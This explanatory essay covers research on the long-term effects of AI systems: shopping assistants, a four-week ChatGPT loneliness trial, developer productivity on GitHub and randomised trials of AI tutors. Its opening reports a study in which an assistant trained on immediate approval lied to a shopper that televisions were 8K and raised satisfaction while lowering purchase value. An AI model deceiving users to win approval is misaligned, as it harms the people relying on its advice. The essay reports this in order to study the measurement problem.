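When the evaluator judged the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero. One assistant trained this way told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the three televisions were 8K, when none were. When the evaluator judged the advice after the purchase, satisfaction and value both rose.

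Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate judgements, and the other half used one trained on hindsight. Participants rated the advice from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

| Assistant trained on | First rating | Rating after outcome | Average value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
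| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the first ratings would have found the assistant trained on immediate approval about as good as the one trained on hindsight. The first rating correlated with the real value of the purchase only for the assistant trained on hindsight. Immediate approval therefore seems to have been informative until it became the training target, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

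The method can help even if the simulation is inaccurate. If the assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the television in the simulated living room still won't have it, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. This works only if the assistant's claims don't affect the simulation, so Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

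Shopping is easy to simulate because a table of features already contains the outcome. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for longer chains of cause and effect. Simulating whether a year of daily conversations makes somebody lonelier would require knowing how such conversations affect people, which researchers can learn only by studying users.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

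OpenAI had already helped run a study of this kind with MIT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the team registered its questions in advance and paid each participant $100. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

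People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and saw less of other people, even after the team accounted for their answers at the start. But the researchers didn't control how long people chatted beyond the daily minimum, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have chatted more. Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but every group used a chatbot, so the holidays or the time of year could explain the drop.

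Comparisons between the randomly assigned groups are stronger evidence, though the differences were about a tenth of a point or less on scales of 1 to 4 and 1 to 5. For the same amount of daily use, people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These advantages shrank or disappeared among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Random assignment doesn't fully protect this comparison, because voice users chose to chat for longer, and adjusting for that time can make the groups less comparable.

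A benchmark that graded single replies for warmth might have favored the text chatbot, even though its users ended up slightly more dependent on it. An automatic classifier found empathy in 47% of the text chatbot's messages, compared with 43% for the engaging voice chatbot and 29% for the neutral one. The text chatbot also reminded people most often of the value of human contact.

Fang and colleagues published their results a month before OpenAI's April update, so they didn't test it. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year. A four-week trial before each would have taken about five months in total, plus time to recruit people and analyse the results.

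### Programmers' output

Simulated long tasks, such as running a vending machine, test whether an agent can keep working, but not what happens when people use its work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied this with data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In this observational study, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed.

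The three kinds of tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Developers who adopted all three increased their commits, which are saved bundles of changes, by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

The first and last of these figures cover different tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software directly. For the other two kinds of tool combined, commits still rose much more than releases (140% versus 30%). The gap was even wider for agents that work alongside a programmer, which raised the number of lines of code by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%.

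Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the code AI produces is a poor substitute for this work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1/0.25. If code and human work both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by only 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by 26%. A coding benchmark could fail to measure this limit, because it typically checks whether a program passes its tests and has no later stage where people must review and release it.

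The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

Developers were not randomly assigned to use the tools, so some of the increase in coding could have another cause, such as developers adopting a tool just as a busy project begins. Demirer and colleagues reduced this risk by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by repeating the analysis on coding tools without AI. They could judge software quality only indirectly, and the data omit much of the software that companies write for their own use.

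Asking programmers whether a tool helps them is not a reliable way to find out. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% less productive, though the developers thought they had become about 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but Liang's shoppers showed a similar gap between impression and result.

### AI tutors with opposite results

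Three randomised trials reported in 2026 measured the effects of AI tools on students over weeks or months. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google & Fab AI, 2026) tested Gemini in mathematics lessons at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) tested a study assistant based on GPT-4o at the University of Maryland. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed themselves.

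| | Google & Fab AI | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 48 classes | 2,379 with 30 instructors | 7,200 in 55 classes |
| Duration | 8 weeks of lessons | One semester | Full terms over three semesters |
| Outcome | Independent mathematics test | Final course grade | Exams without AI |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | −0.37 SD | +0.32 SD |

SD stands for standard deviation, a measure of how spread out students' scores are. A gain of 0.26 SD moves a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The Maryland figure comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimate was −0.29 SD, but the evidence for it was weaker.

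In Sierra Leone, teachers planned and introduced each lesson, had pupils work in pairs with Gemini, and then led a discussion. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2%. The trial compared this whole arrangement with ordinary lessons, so it doesn't show how much Gemini contributed by itself. Stronger pupils benefited more. If the reported trend is linear, a pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD, and a pupil one standard deviation below gained about 0.06 SD. Neither a single average nor a benchmark of how well the model explains fractions would show this difference.

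At Maryland, about 74% of students' requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, while 11% involved practice or test preparation and under 1% were for feedback on their own work. Students with access to the tutor also participated much less in online course activities, by 0.90 standard deviations. The tutor could get full marks for correct explanations on a benchmark that doesn't measure this drop in participation.

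But the fall in grades may overstate the loss of learning. The activities that declined included quizzes and assignment submissions, which often count towards a final grade. A student who skipped them could get a lower grade despite knowing the material just as well. The study also randomised instructors rather than individual students, and it had only 30 instructors.

Li and colleagues used exams that students took without AI, so their result is better evidence about learning. They attribute the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own classes. The trial can't confirm this explanation, because the comparison classes received their tools later and no group received a standard chatbot. Maryland's instructors could also choose the tool's course materials and whether it taught directly or acted as a tutor, so giving instructors some control does not guarantee a gain.

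Who did the research doesn't fully explain the results either. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the university finding with a study involving the same researcher, which found tentative signs that a little AI-powered practice might help struggling middle-school pupils with mathematics.

Li and colleagues found that exam scores rose but satisfaction with the course or instructor did not change significantly (the estimate was −0.11 SD), so course evaluations would have missed the benefit. This is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Asking people later would reveal a bad purchase, but students may not notice how much they have learned.

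Homework scores can be even more misleading. Fortune (2026) describes research on 26,811 Chinese pupils in which adopting AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, but monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. The decline was worst after two years, much longer than any trial in the table lasted.

### The cost of waiting for effects

The Sierra Leone trial lasted from 6 October to 5 December 2025. On 18 November, Google switched the pupils from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro. Google & Fab AI accepted this because an ordinary classroom would also have switched, but the result can't be attributed to either model alone. Google announced the findings in June 2026, in Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*.

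The Maryland trial took longer to report. It ran in autumn 2025 with a tutor built on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched in May 2024. When the working paper appeared in October 2026, a university deciding whether to buy a tutor was reading about a model almost two and a half years old.

Trials also need many people. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so their results are not independent. If a tenth of the variation in scores comes from differences between classes, the 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone provide about as much information as 390 independent ones. This helps explain the wide 95% confidence interval for their average gain, from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Payments to the 981 people in the ChatGPT trial came to about $98,000, whereas a NanoGPT contestant can measure a newly trained model's loss for less than five cents.

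*StudentBench* (2026) adds new AI tutors to a continuing study as they become available, so testing a new model does not require a new study. It randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring and compares their gains on questions from the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, but improvement on one exam is a narrow measure of a tutor's effect on a student.

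Some findings may also hold for newer models. A tutor that does students' exercises for them could weaken their learning whether it runs on GPT-4o or a much better model. The bottleneck in software releases may not last as long, because agents that review code reliably would remove part of it.

A developer could also release an update but keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for several months. This would reveal some slow effects without delaying the release, though most users would already have experienced any harm before the results arrived. To detect an effect that takes two years to peak, as the exam losses in China did, the developer would have to run both versions for that long.
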